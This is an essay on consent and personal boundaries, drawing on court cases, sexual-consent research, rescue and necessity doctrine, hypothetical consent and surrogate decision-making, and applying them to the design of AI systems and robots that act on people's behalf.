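Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) argue in *Not What I Agreed To* that in the serious cases the victim validly consents, but to a different act from the one that takes place. The conventions that give words their meaning determine which act someone agreed to. If a man secretly removes a condom, the sex that follows is not what his partner agreed to, whereas a white lie leaves the act the same. This is close to Brown's reasoning about the ear, that the patient validly consented, but to an operation the surgeon didn't perform.

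A rule about bodily boundaries needs conventions about what people are agreeing to, because physical differences aren't enough. A physical test can distinguish removing a condom, which changes what touches the other person's body, from lying about a job, which does not. But *Not What I Agreed To* also discusses deception about identity, which many people would count as sexual assault. Physical measurements would miss this deception, as in Hurd's example of the supposed Robert Redford.

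Conditions that people state aloud are harder to classify. Suppose a woman says she will have sex with a man only if he is unmarried, and he lies about being married. Marital status probably isn't part of what the word "sex" conventionally describes, but she has made it part of this agreement, and it would be strange to say he stayed within its terms. If stating a condition is enough to make it part of the agreement, the same must be true of "only if you went to Harvard", and many people would hesitate to call that lie a serious violation.

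It seems best to accept this result. When a patient agrees to surgery only if a particular surgeon performs it, the hospital can't substitute someone else just because the patient's reason is silly. How serious the wrong is may still depend on what is at stake, as it does when people exceed other permissions. Counting stated conditions and well-established conventions, but not private deal-breakers, would also give an AI system something it could check. But this leaves out people who didn't state a condition because it seemed too obvious.

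Including private deal-breakers has worse consequences. Ichikawa points out that on Dougherty's 2013 view, someone who hides part of their ancestry from a bigoted partner seriously wrongs the bigot. Dougherty's 2021 book replaced that view, but Ichikawa thinks the new principle may be worse. A fully licensed surgeon with a foreign degree might work in a xenophobic town where some patients might not intend to let such a surgeon operate, and the surgeon can't tell which. On Ichikawa's reading of the principle, operating without specific evidence of a patient's intentions falls outside that patient's consent, even if the patient doesn't mind. Dougherty could reply that anyone who agrees to surgery in a hospital is, by convention, agreeing to surgery by any qualified person who works there. That reply is good, but it relies on convention to exclude the prejudice.

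### The electrician

Dalrymple's surgeon has permission to cut "for the purpose of excising a cancerous tumour". The purpose is part of the permission, but the second tumour and the left ear suggest that it can't be the whole of it. Critch gives an example of an act that would serve the purpose but isn't permitted. Normally, the outside world affects your home only through your decisions. When you hire an electrician, you open this boundary for electrical repairs, and the repairs then become a boundary between the electrician and the rest of your life. He may not sneak in to unplug your heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

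Critch says it would be a violation if the electrician hacked your thermostat and used it to send your mother a message from your email account, even if the message asked her to bring wire cutters. The message would be about electrical work and would help with the job, but sending it would use something you never gave him access to. Critch doesn't want the rule to be too fussy, though. If the electrician overhears you talking about a television series and makes a joke, he has gone slightly outside his work, but nobody should mind.

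Critch uses the example to introduce what he calls scoped consequentialism. A consequentialist agent chooses actions for their results. A scoped one has both a goal and a scope, and looks for effective ways to achieve the goal among the actions that the scope allows. Let U(a) stand for how well an action a achieves the goal, and S for the set of actions within the scope. The agent then solves

maximise U(a), choosing only from actions a in S.

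A designer might be tempted to turn this into a single objective by subtracting a penalty. If C(a) measures how far an action goes outside the scope and λ is the price of doing so, the agent would

maximise U(a) − λC(a), choosing from all actions.

Critch thinks that combining the goal and the scope in this way is a mistake. One problem is that if the penalty for leaving the scope is finite, a large enough benefit will justify leaving it. The surgeon in *Mohr* reasoned much like this when he operated on the left ear because it was in worse condition. Under the first formula, the condition of the left ear doesn't affect whether he may operate on it.

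Critch adds that a scope can limit what an agent is supposed to think about. This is sensible if it stops the electrician from reading the letters on your desk, but an electrician should notice the smell of gas, and a surgeon should notice a second tumour. It would be better to let the agent report what it finds outside its scope but not act on it without permission.

The formula is only as good as S, and the electrician's customers rarely write S down. Their intentions don't settle what S includes, since most of them have never thought about whether he may switch off the power for an hour. The purpose of the job is too broad a test, because it would permit the email about the wire cutters. Custom is a better guide than either, as both sides know that electricians switch off the power and move furniture but don't use customers' email. Where custom is unclear, as with drilling through a tiled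 wall, the electrician can ask, and he has more reason to ask when the damage would be harder to repair.

Custom gives less guidance about things that no human worker could do. A robot electrician might map every object in the house with its sensors while looking for a fault, and people have had no chance to form expectations about such mapping. AI agents that work through someone's accounts raise the same problem. A cautious designer could treat any action without an established custom as outside the scope of consent until the customer agrees to it, though the customer would then have to answer more questions.

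## How consent is shown: everyday contact and intimacy

People give most permissions without words. They hold out a hand for someone to shake, stand back from an open door or roll up a sleeve for the nurse. An AI system that asked every time would be exhausting to live with, and one that guessed would sometimes be wrong. Courts have faced the same problem and have two quite different ways of explaining why a person who touched someone without asking did nothing wrong.

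### An arm held up

In 1891 the highest court in Massachusetts considered the case of Mary O'Brien, whom a ship's surgeon had vaccinated on the voyage from Queenstown to Boston. According to Justice Knowlton's opinion in *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co.*, about 200 women passengers gathered below deck and filed past the surgeon, who looked at their arms and vaccinated those with no mark from an earlier vaccination. Each woman received a card as a certificate, and anyone who reached Boston without one faced quarantine or vaccination by the port physician. The surgeon told O'Brien that she had no mark and should be vaccinated. She replied that she had been vaccinated before and that it had left no mark. She then held up her arm, and afterwards she took the card and used it at quarantine.

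O'Brien sued for assault and lost. Knowlton held that the surgeon could go only by her "overt acts", and that if these indicated consent, her unexpressed feelings made no difference. This is implied consent in the strict sense, meaning consent given by conduct instead of words. O'Brien had watched the women ahead of her, so she knew what would happen if she held up her arm.

The ruling seems right about the arm, but it seems to dismiss the remark a little too quickly. O'Brien had just told the surgeon something that suggested she didn't need the vaccine, and he could quickly have found out whether she was objecting. The queue, the surgeon's authority and the prospect of quarantine all made it harder for her to say more. Knowlton noted that none of the women had objected, and thought their conduct showed that they wanted the vaccination, but women who felt unable to object would have behaved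 the same way.

### Jostling on the underground

In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), an English court called every person's body inviolate. According to LawProf's summary, two police officers suspected a woman of soliciting, and when she walked away, one of them grabbed her arm. She swore and scratched the officer, and a court convicted her of assault. The appeal court overturned the conviction because the officer had committed a battery by holding her.

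If even the slightest touch can be a battery, the law has to explain why people may bump into each other in a crowded station. Steyn (2023), in *Kevin Marland v Director of Public Prosecutions*, quotes Lord Justice Robert Goff's answer. The older explanation was that people who go out in public impliedly consent to being bumped, because they expose themselves to the risk of it. Goff said that courts now more commonly recognised a general exception for contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". The exception covers jostling in a supermarket, a handshake at a party and a tap on the shoulder to get someone's attention. It doesn't cover restraining someone, or continuing to tap a person who is obviously ignoring you, though Goff thought a lost or distressed person could tap a second time.

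The newer explanation is better, because people who walk home through a rough area risk robbery without consenting to it. Cases of refusal also support it. Suppose a man on a packed train wears a badge asking people not to touch him. A passenger who has to squeeze past him to get off does nothing wrong, although the man has clearly refused. So his consent can't have been what made such contact permissible before he put on the badge. A convention made it permissible, because trains would be unusable otherwise. But if an acquaintance sees the badge and slaps him on the back anyway, that seems wrong, because custom allows the slap only if the person hasn't objected.

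*Marland* shows how much an objection matters. Kevin Marland's partner had left a pub drunk and was walking along a road in the dark. By his own account, he grabbed her by both shoulders to take her to his car, six feet away, knowing that she didn't want to go. He let go and she fell. His lawyer argued that a person can have implied consent to touch someone who is refusing. Steyn rejected this and upheld the conviction, saying that a man may not use implied consent to override a refusal because he thinks he knows what is best for a woman. She distinguished an earlier case in which a police officer had steadied a drunk woman on steep steps, because the officer had not acted against the woman's will.

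An AI system could follow a rule like this without knowing much about what people value. It would need a list of customary contacts and would have to stop any avoidable contact when the person objected.

### The boss, the dinner guest and the tourist

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) gives the example of Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent. The boss's personal space is a boundary, and the protocol for crossing it is to ask. There is no physical barrier around the boss, so the norm must create the boundary, although Critch warns that he doesn't just mean social norms by "boundaries". In an office where colleagues always greet each other with a hug, Alex wouldn't need to ask.

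The example works less well when the roles are reversed. If the boss asks Alex for a hug, she follows the same protocol, but Alex may say yes because she decides his salary. The protocol ensures that one person asks and the other answers, but not that the answer is free.

In a forum discussion of boundaries, one commenter asked how the theory should treat a guest who enters a house and eats the owner's food by invitation, and a tourist who visits a country and intends to leave. Another described a boundary as a filter whose manager decides what to let in. This description fits both cases, but the host leaves more of the terms unstated. A tourist's visa usually specifies how long he may stay and whether he may work, so an official can check whether he has complied. The host says only "come to dinner", and the guest has to know that he may eat what is on the table and use the bathroom, but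 not read the letters in the desk. He is also expected to judge when to leave from signs such as the host yawning.

### How people signal sexual consent

Sex presents the same difficulties as the dinner party, but the stakes are much higher. *By the semi-mystical appearance of a condom* (Hickman and Muehlenhard, 1999) is one of the early studies of how people signal that they are willing. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask 378 undergraduates how they would interpret their own and a date's signals in hypothetical situations, and how they actually communicated consent.

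Researchers have since sorted such signals into five types, which Upadhyay, Lavis and Proeve (2025) list in *The Effectiveness of Affirmative Sexual Consent Cues*:

- direct words, such as "will you have sex with me?";
- indirect words, such as asking to get a condom;
- direct actions, such as undressing;
- indirect actions, such as sexual touching;
- statements about being drunk.

Most signals of consent are indirect. *I Wouldn't Believe Her at First*, a study of young people in Nairobi, cites earlier research in which young people relied "overwhelmingly" on implicit signals and often considered direct talk awkward or taboo. The signals it lists include not resisting a partner's advances. According to Newswise, Nicole Bedera's research on American college men similarly found that they often treated a partner's behaviour as sufficient consent.

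Yet many people say that such behaviour isn't consent. *Beliefs and Violent Behavior in Interpersonal Relationships of Young Adults*, a systematic review, describes a study by King and colleagues in which 550 people rated combinations of non-verbal behaviour. In that study, 43.1% of the women and 20.3% of the men rated every combination zero, meaning "definitely not" consent. If people act on these signals as often as the other research suggests, some men are relying on behaviour that their partners would say could never count as consent.

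Stillness is especially hard to interpret. *'If her body responds then you know she wants it'* reports that young people in focus groups in Ecuador and Uganda said someone who doesn't respond to a caress is refusing. Some students in *UK and Australian University Students' Perceptions of the Nature of Sexual Assault* held nearly the opposite view, that a person consents unless they say no. A physical response is also an unreliable sign of consent, because a body can respond to touch that the person doesn't want.

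People seem to notice refusal better when someone points out the signs. Upadhyay and colleagues gave Australian students one of three versions of a story in which Amy starts a sexual encounter with Jeff. In one, Jeff gives no clear signals. In another, he pushes her away, moves her hand and shakes his head. In the third, he only tries to keep his clothes on, avoids her eyes and looks uninterested. Students rated how far Jeff consented at an average of 35.0 with no clear signals, 26.6 with the explicit refusals and 26.5 with the subtle ones. They therefore took the subtle refusals as seriously as the explicit ones, although they ranked them as less effective. Men rated Jeff as more willing than women did in all three versions.

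The study is small, and its methods section gives 148 participants, only 36 of them men, while its abstract gives 167. The written format also makes the task easier, because mentioning Jeff's expression draws the reader's attention to it, whereas Amy has to notice it unprompted in a dark room.

The same gesture can also mean different things to different couples. *Blurred Concepts of Consent*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2007 experiment in which Terry Humphreys gave over 400 students a scene where a woman gave an ambiguous, non-verbal response to an advance. Her response was the same in every version, but some students read that the couple were on a first date, others that they had been dating for three months, and others that they had been married for two years. The article cites the experiment as evidence that many couples assume consent instead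 of seeking it.

### Requiring a yes

Under the affirmative-consent standard, sex requires a positive sign of agreement, not just the absence of a "no". A well-known early version came from Antioch College in Ohio. Overland's *The hidden politics of consent* (2018) says that young women there developed it in 1993 in response to rape on campus, and that the media scrutinized it intensely. Bianchi's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2022) quotes a current example from Yale, which requires a clear yes, "verbal or otherwise", to specific sexual activity. Yale doesn't allow anyone to infer consent from clothing, flirting, drinking or what a partner agreed to last time.

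The best reason for the standard is that frightened people sometimes freeze. Bianchi cites the legal scholar Michelle Anderson, who points out that sexual aggression can cause dissociation and paralysis, so the victim lies silent and still without consenting. Treating silence as consent would therefore remove protection from the people least able to object. Requiring more than silence means willing people have to put up with an occasional awkward question, but that seems a minor inconvenience, particularly as men tend to see more sexual intent in women's behaviour than women mean to show.

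One objection is that the standard misdescribes willing partners. Two people on a sofa may lean towards each other and kiss without either asking or answering, and a couple married for thirty years may do the same every night. If only words count, most of this is a violation, which is absurd. Yale avoids the problem by accepting a non-verbal yes, but then somebody has to interpret behaviour again. Stephen Schulhofer, a legal scholar who defends the standard, thinks it is usually sensible to infer willingness when silence accompanies passionate kissing and touching. Anderson replies that people may choose kissing and touching because they want to avoid intercourse and its health risks. She concludes that once partners are touching passionately, the standard "melts into" the older one, in which silence is consent.

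I don't think this defeats the standard, because a rule can count a kiss as agreement to kissing and nothing more. But the rule then requires a separate yes for each serious step, which some couples will find tiresome.

The other main objection is that people can say yes under pressure. Yale excludes threats, coercion and force, but a person may also agree to avoid an argument, or because refusing last time led to a week of sulking. Bianchi says that women sometimes agree to sex to prevent conflict or even further violence. Woodard argues in *Bad Sex and Consent* that a wide range of sex wrongs people who consented to it, and not always because something made their consent invalid. The writer Katherine Angel raises a related worry in *Complicating Consent*, an interview with The Millions. People don't always know what they want, and she thinks some talk of consent implies that women can be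 safe from violence only if they know.

### Invitations and ways out

In a 2018 paper that Bianchi quotes at length, the philosopher Quill Kukla objects to the usual picture of consent, in which one person makes a request and the other grants or refuses it. Granting a request is doing someone a favour, and people don't generally want a partner to have sex with them as a favour. Kukla thinks good sex more often begins with an invitation. Someone who invites you makes it clear that they hope you will accept, but leaves you free to decline. If you do, they may be disappointed, but they have no right to feel aggrieved.

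Kukla also thinks that offering sex as a gift can be a normal part of a healthy relationship. A long-term partner may do so out of generosity, without much desire of their own. This conflicts with many sex education courses, which teach that everyone must be enthusiastic. Kukla's view fits better with the difference between consenting to sex and wanting it.

Kukla says that people accept invitations rather than consent to them. But accepting an invitation waives a claim, so a safety rule can count it as consent. According to Sinister Wisdom's review, Kukla's 2025 book still treats consent as necessary at all times, and adds what Kukla calls scaffolding, meaning social and personal arrangements that support people's choices. These include sex education, access to contraceptives and agreed ways of stopping.

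A safe word is one such way of stopping. People who practise BDSM (sex involving restraint, pain or power play) agree on a word that ends the activity at once, partly because "no" may be part of the role they are playing. Whoever uses it doesn't have to explain why or accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Kukla wants all teenagers to learn about safe words.

Bianchi doubts that invitations are kinder than requests. Turning down an invitation seems rude, especially for women, because people expect them to be polite. When a man in a bar offers a woman a drink as something they would both enjoy, she has to explain why she is refusing something nice if she declines. Bianchi adds that if ordinary partners need a safe word because "stop" is no longer clear, something has already gone wrong between them.

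The point about politeness is good and applies to machines too. A friendly assistant that presents everything as a treat may be harder to refuse than one that asks plainly. But Bianchi's remark about safe words is a weak argument against using them. A man who would ignore "stop" would probably ignore a safe word too, but most partners are not like that, and a word that carries no accusation makes it easier for a nervous person to end things early.

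### Changing one's mind

Agreed ways of stopping are useful only if people are allowed to stop. Under Yale's policy, consent must be ongoing, and any participant can revoke it at any time. Kukla says that a person can back out of sex for any reason, even moments before it begins, without owing anyone regret. Kukla thinks the same of other intimate uses of the body, such as donating an organ, carrying a child for someone else or taking part in medical research.

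Consent to a continuing act therefore has to last as long as the act does, and whoever relies on it has to keep checking that it is still there. Critch's test of whether a crossing accords with the other party's decision rule also has to be applied throughout the act, because a person who decides to open a boundary may decide to close it again a minute later.

Suppose a massage robot asks every ten minutes whether to continue. If its customer changes her mind at a random moment and waits for the next question, the robot will go on five minutes too long on average. Asking every ten seconds would almost remove the delay but ruin the massage. A better robot would stop whenever she tells it to, and watch for signs such as flinching or going rigid in case she doesn't feel able to speak.

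A person who falls asleep during sex can't withdraw consent. Under Yale's policy, nobody can obtain consent from a sleeping person. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients, but those patients agreed beforehand to be unconscious because the operation couldn't go ahead otherwise. Sex doesn't require anyone to be asleep, and a partner who wants to continue can wait until the other person wakes up.

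Withdrawal also can't always take effect instantly. It ends the other person's permission to carry on with the task, but they still have a duty to stop safely. A host who asks a guest to leave has to give him time to find his coat. If a patient under local anaesthetic tells the surgeon to stop, the surgeon should remove no more tissue but still has to close the wound.

### Counting only an explicit yes

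An AI system that recognised only explicit tokens of consent, such as a spoken "yes", a signature or a tap on a button, would avoid all this interpretation but wrongly forbid a good deal. A care robot designed this way would refuse to steady a stroke patient who can't speak but is holding out his arm. It would also have to get an answer before tapping a deaf person on the shoulder to warn her about a pan on the stove.

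The things it would wrongly permit are worse. It would accept Alex's yes to his boss and a yes from someone who is afraid of an argument. If a customer agreed at the start and then went rigid, it would continue because she hadn't pressed anything.

It seems better to treat signals for and against a crossing differently. Before anything more serious than customary contact, the system would need a clear yes, either in words or in a gesture with a well-established meaning, such as O'Brien's raised arm without her remark. But it would stop and ask at the slightest sign of reluctance. This fits the studies fairly well, since many women say that no non-verbal behaviour amounts to consent, while people seem able to recognise even subtle refusals once they notice them. The system would sometimes stop when nothing was wrong, but this would usually delay the person by only a few seconds.

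This still doesn't deal with someone who says yes under pressure and shows no reluctance. The system could also check whether whoever is asking controls something the person would be afraid to lose by refusing, which doesn't require reading the person's mind. Alex's boss does, and so would a care robot that asked permission to bathe someone and also decided when to unlock the front door.

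## Rescue and emergencies: acting when nobody can be asked

A care robot that needs a clear yes before doing anything serious will wait too long if its owner has collapsed on the kitchen floor. In other emergencies, the owner might be awake but unaware of the danger, such as a gas leak, or he might know exactly what is wrong and refuse help. Rescuers need a different justification in each case, and sometimes they have none.

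### The surgeon in the wreckage

English judges had no clear authority on treating patients who couldn't consent until the House of Lords decided *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* in 1989. F was a 36-year-old woman with the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She lived in a mental hospital and had a sexual relationship with another patient. Psychiatrists thought pregnancy would be disastrous for her, and there were serious objections to the usual contraceptives. She couldn't consent to sterilisation, and no court had the power to consent for her. The judges held that the operation would still be lawful because it was in her best interests.

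Lord Goff, who had explained in *Collins v Wilcock* why jostling is lawful, refused to treat medical care as another kind of everyday contact. He relied instead on necessity, which requires that it be impracticable to communicate with the person being helped, and that the action be what a reasonable person would do in the best interests of the person being helped. His examples include someone pulling another person out of the path of a vehicle, and a surgeon at a railway accident amputating an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage.

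Goff also held that nobody may intervene if a more appropriate person is available and willing, or if the intervention is against the person's known wishes, so far as they can form such wishes rationally. A surgeon treating someone who will soon wake up should do no more than is reasonably required before then.

This makes a fairly short rule for a machine. The care robot would check that it can't get an answer in time, that it knows of no refusal and that nobody better placed to help is coming. It would then do only what can't wait. It would need to know very little about its owner, because nearly everyone wants to survive.

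Lord Goff saw no point in waiting when a patient will never be able to answer, so necessity extends to dentistry, sterilisation, dressing them and putting them to bed. Lord Brandon held that treatment is in such a patient's best interests only if its purpose is to save their life, improve their health or prevent it from getting worse. F's sterilisation met this test even though she was physically healthy. Brandon thought doctors should involve a court in such operations, partly because they are usually irreversible and somebody might want one for improper reasons. A machine should certainly not make such a decision alone.

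### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. Mill thinks that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and this man "does not desire to fall into the river".

The man may well struggle, but he is resisting what he takes to be an interruption to his walk, not a rescue from drowning. O'Neill says consent is opaque, meaning that it applies to a situation as the person understands it, and the man's resistance is opaque in the same way.

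Mill's argument applies only when the harm is certain. Without that limit, it would justify far too much. Someone could use it to defend snatching cigarettes from smokers, since smokers don't desire lung cancer. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks nobody but the person at risk can judge whether the risk is worth taking, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

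An AI system's predictions will rarely be certain, so its designers would have to decide how probable the collapse must be before the system intervenes. If they set the threshold low, the system would start forcibly stopping people who knowingly take risks, such as mountain climbers.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) gives a version of the case in which the rescuer can't warn the walker because they share no language and the interpreter will take time to arrive. A phone can now translate a warning almost at once. The House of Lords noted a similar change in the law of the sea. A captain far from home could once act for the ship's owner without instructions because he had no way to reach the owner, but modern communications have removed that difficulty. An AI system that speaks most languages will seldom have the excuse that it couldn't explain the danger,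 but it may notice some dangers so late that only a shove will help.

### Consent that nobody gave

People often justify such rescues by saying that the person would have agreed. Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to under stated conditions, such as being awake or knowing about the bridge. A doctor who acts on a guess about what the patient would agree to is relying on presumed consent. Goff's principle of necessity is based instead on the patient's interests, and the patient's wishes mainly limit what the doctor may do.

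One objection to hypothetical consent is that it is "no consent at all", as Enoch puts it, adapting a remark by Ronald Dworkin. Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as water that would have been available under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

Enoch also considers the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for acting. An unconscious woman needs a blood transfusion, and she would have agreed to it because she wants to live and cares about her family. These reasons seem good enough to justify treating her, whether or not anyone mentions what she would have said.

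Enoch replies that it may not matter why she would have agreed. She might have feared death, obeyed her doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in all these cases but not when she would have refused, her hypothetical consent better explains why it is permissible than any one of her reasons does.

To show that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, Enoch compares her with another unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids her to accept blood (a rule more often associated with Jehovah's Witnesses). Both women would benefit equally from surviving, and neither has given or refused consent. Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may treat the Christian Scientist, but is confident that treating her is more problematic than treating the first patient.

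A third unconscious patient would also have refused, because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to give him the blood. The patient may regard his fear as a nuisance he would like to be rid of, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to have the commitment that makes her refuse. Enoch considers overriding that commitment a kind of assault on her self. Hypothetical consent therefore matters when it shows what someone is deeply committed to.

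Enoch acknowledges that this only partly answers the first objection. Enoch distinguishes two concerns people have in mind when they talk about autonomy. One is non-alienation, meaning that your life should fit your deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, meaning that some decisions are yours to make. If Enoch's daughter refuses to pass the salt because she worries about Enoch's health, she threatens no deep commitment, but the decision still isn't hers. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty, so "she would have said yes" doesn't make it permissible to have sex with someone who said no.

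Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. An AI system that predicts people well could constantly make the mistake of acting without asking because it expects a yes. It should use predictions about what someone would permit only when it can't ask them.

### The patient who says no

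Presumed consent does not apply when a patient is awake and understands the situation. A doctor who treats an adult of sound mind without consent commits a trespass under the House of Lords' rule, however small the force involved. The law therefore protects a competent patient who refuses a blood transfusion, even if she will die without it.

Enoch is less sure about the morality of this. Enoch suggests that it may be permissible to transfuse the man who fears needles even when he is awake and refusing, but not the Christian Scientist. That is reasonable for two imaginary patients whose thoughts we know, but it would be a bad instruction for a machine, which would have to decide which refusals come from a person's real self and could override the rest. A doctor might check whether panic has temporarily left the man unable to decide, and might offer him a sedative or a numbing cream. If he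 still understands and still refuses, the system should accept his refusal.

### Instructions from an earlier self

A patient can spare others from guessing by leaving an advance directive, a document listing the treatments they would accept or refuse if they lost the capacity to decide. Unlike hypothetical consent, it records a decision the patient actually made.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that most people never write an advance directive, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation they end up in. Someone who wrote "no machines" while thinking of years in a coma may not have meant two days on a ventilator with pneumonia. The second tumour raised the same difficulty, but that surgeon could wait and ask the patient.

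People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable but roughly 30% changed unpredictably. A directive from ten years ago is good evidence, but weaker than one from last month.

In a Ulysses contract, the earlier self expects the later one to disagree. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Similarly, someone with bipolar disorder might, while well, ask doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses.

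Enoch describes a similar conflict in a weak-willed Christian Scientist who has no such contract. The man is as committed to his religion as anyone, but when faced with death he asks for blood. Enoch thinks doctors clearly should give it to him. If the man is unconscious but would have asked for it, Enoch doesn't know whether they should, because the man's deep commitments conflict with his hypothetical consent.

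The best way to decide between the two selves is probably to ask whether the later one has capacity. If he does, he can withdraw his earlier instructions, just as he could withdraw consent during an operation. If mania has taken away the woman's capacity, her earlier instructions are the only competent decision available. A gambler who knows what he is doing at midnight but will hate it in the morning falls between these cases. Suppose he has told his AI assistant not to help him bet, whatever he says later. The assistant can follow that instruction fairly safely, because declining to place a bet crosses no boundary. Holding someone down for an injection does cross one, so it should require much stronger evidence that the earlier self ought to prevail.

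### How well relatives guess

Without a directive, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Lawyers and ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the standard's factual question about what the patient would have decided from its moral claim that people should act on the answer.

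In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the 16 studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 hypothetical scenarios, more than 90% of which concerned treatment to save or sustain life. Patients said what they would want and surrogates independently predicted their answers, giving 19,526 pairs of responses. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

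*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a later review, gives a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

Even these figures may overstate how well relatives can predict a patient's choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, found that surrogates and patients agreed 76.5% of the time overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. In the scenario about a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates scored 87%, and a stranger who always guessed no would have scored 90.5%. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

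Evidence is mixed on whether families judge a patient's wishes more accurately after discussing them. The 2006 review found no significant improvement from earlier discussions, though a 1994 study in the dementia review linked them to a 29% increase in accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* (2025) suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is of little benefit if their accuracy doesn't improve.

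Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites an American study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. They may reject the moral claim behind substituted judgment, that a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen, and many patients might not mind.

The stroke study supports the short rule for emergencies. When nearly everyone wants a treatment, the system does best by giving it unless there is evidence of a refusal, without modeling the individual. The rule doesn't help with choices on which people differ, such as whether to have months of treatment with a small chance of recovery.

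### A model of the patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using statistics to help with treatment choices for incapacitated patients. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A patient preference predictor would then use facts such as a patient's age, education and religion to estimate what that patient would want.

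The obvious objection is that this treats a person as an average of similar people. The personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, is meant to avoid this. Developers would further train a large language model on material from one patient, such as emails and posts, to simulate that patient's answers.

Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that people can directly read any relevant evidence in the patient's writings, with more context than the model preserves. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but it will at best reflect what similar people want.

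The second half of this seems right and worrying, because a grieving family may be unable to tell a well-supported answer from an invented one. The first half is a little hasty, because a patient who never mentioned ventilators may have left thousands of remarks about pain, dependence and her mother's last year, none of them decisive alone. Language models can identify people from scattered clues in their posts, so they might also infer a preference that no relative would find by reading. A cautious version would make the model show the passages it relied on, so that the family could judge them.

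*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that research has yet to show whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do. To test a P4 fairly, researchers would have to compare its predictions with patients' own answers, and its accuracy with that of always choosing the most popular treatment. A score of 75% could be impressive or useless, depending on how well that simple rule scores.

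It is also unclear what a model should predict. A model trained on the weak-willed believer's messages might predict that he would ask for a blood transfusion, or its output might reflect the faith he professes. Better data wouldn't settle which answer doctors should follow. Training on someone's private messages also requires separate permission, and a person who can give it could write a directive at the same time, though no directive covers everything.

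*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) emphasises how stressful surrogates find these decisions. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using population-based predictors, but they wanted to keep control of how the predictions were used, and some feared hospitals might use them to deny expensive care. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

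### When nobody acts

A boundary rule can also allow an AI system to do nothing when it could save someone. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, Dalrymple says that withholding a cure pierces no boundary, and that destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely doesn't either, so long as nobody touches their body. This is why he adds food, water and a breathable atmosphere as separate goals.

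One reader asked whether withholding the cure would still be acceptable if the disease was about to cross the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. It would be acceptable if the system only has to respect boundaries, but a system that must also defend them would have to offer the cure.

Whether an omission counts as harm depends on what you compare it with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) makes this comparison explicit, using the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it, so Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and Treatment 1 harms nobody.

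For a list of possible outcomes, and leaving out background circumstances, their measure is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

Here a is what the agent did and y is what happened. The formula compares a with the default action, ā, which might have produced the outcome y*. P is the probability of y* given what actually happened, and U is how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences. The formula adds up how much better off the person would have been under the default and ignores the cases where they would have been worse off.

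The measure requires the preferences that Critch hoped to do without, though a crude utility function U may be enough for matters of life and death. Choosing the default action ā is a larger problem, and Richens and colleagues say they have no general method for it. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because people don't give each other golf clubs by default. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, so she harms him by not doing so. Likewise, a passer-by with no duty of care who lets a patient die fails to benefit him, while a doctor who neglects the standard treatment harms him.

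The default cannot always be whatever people expect of the agent. Richens and colleagues also describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives Treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Since the doctor did what the guidelines required, comparing the treatment with that default reveals no harm. To say that the treatment harmed the patient, you have to compare it with no treatment.

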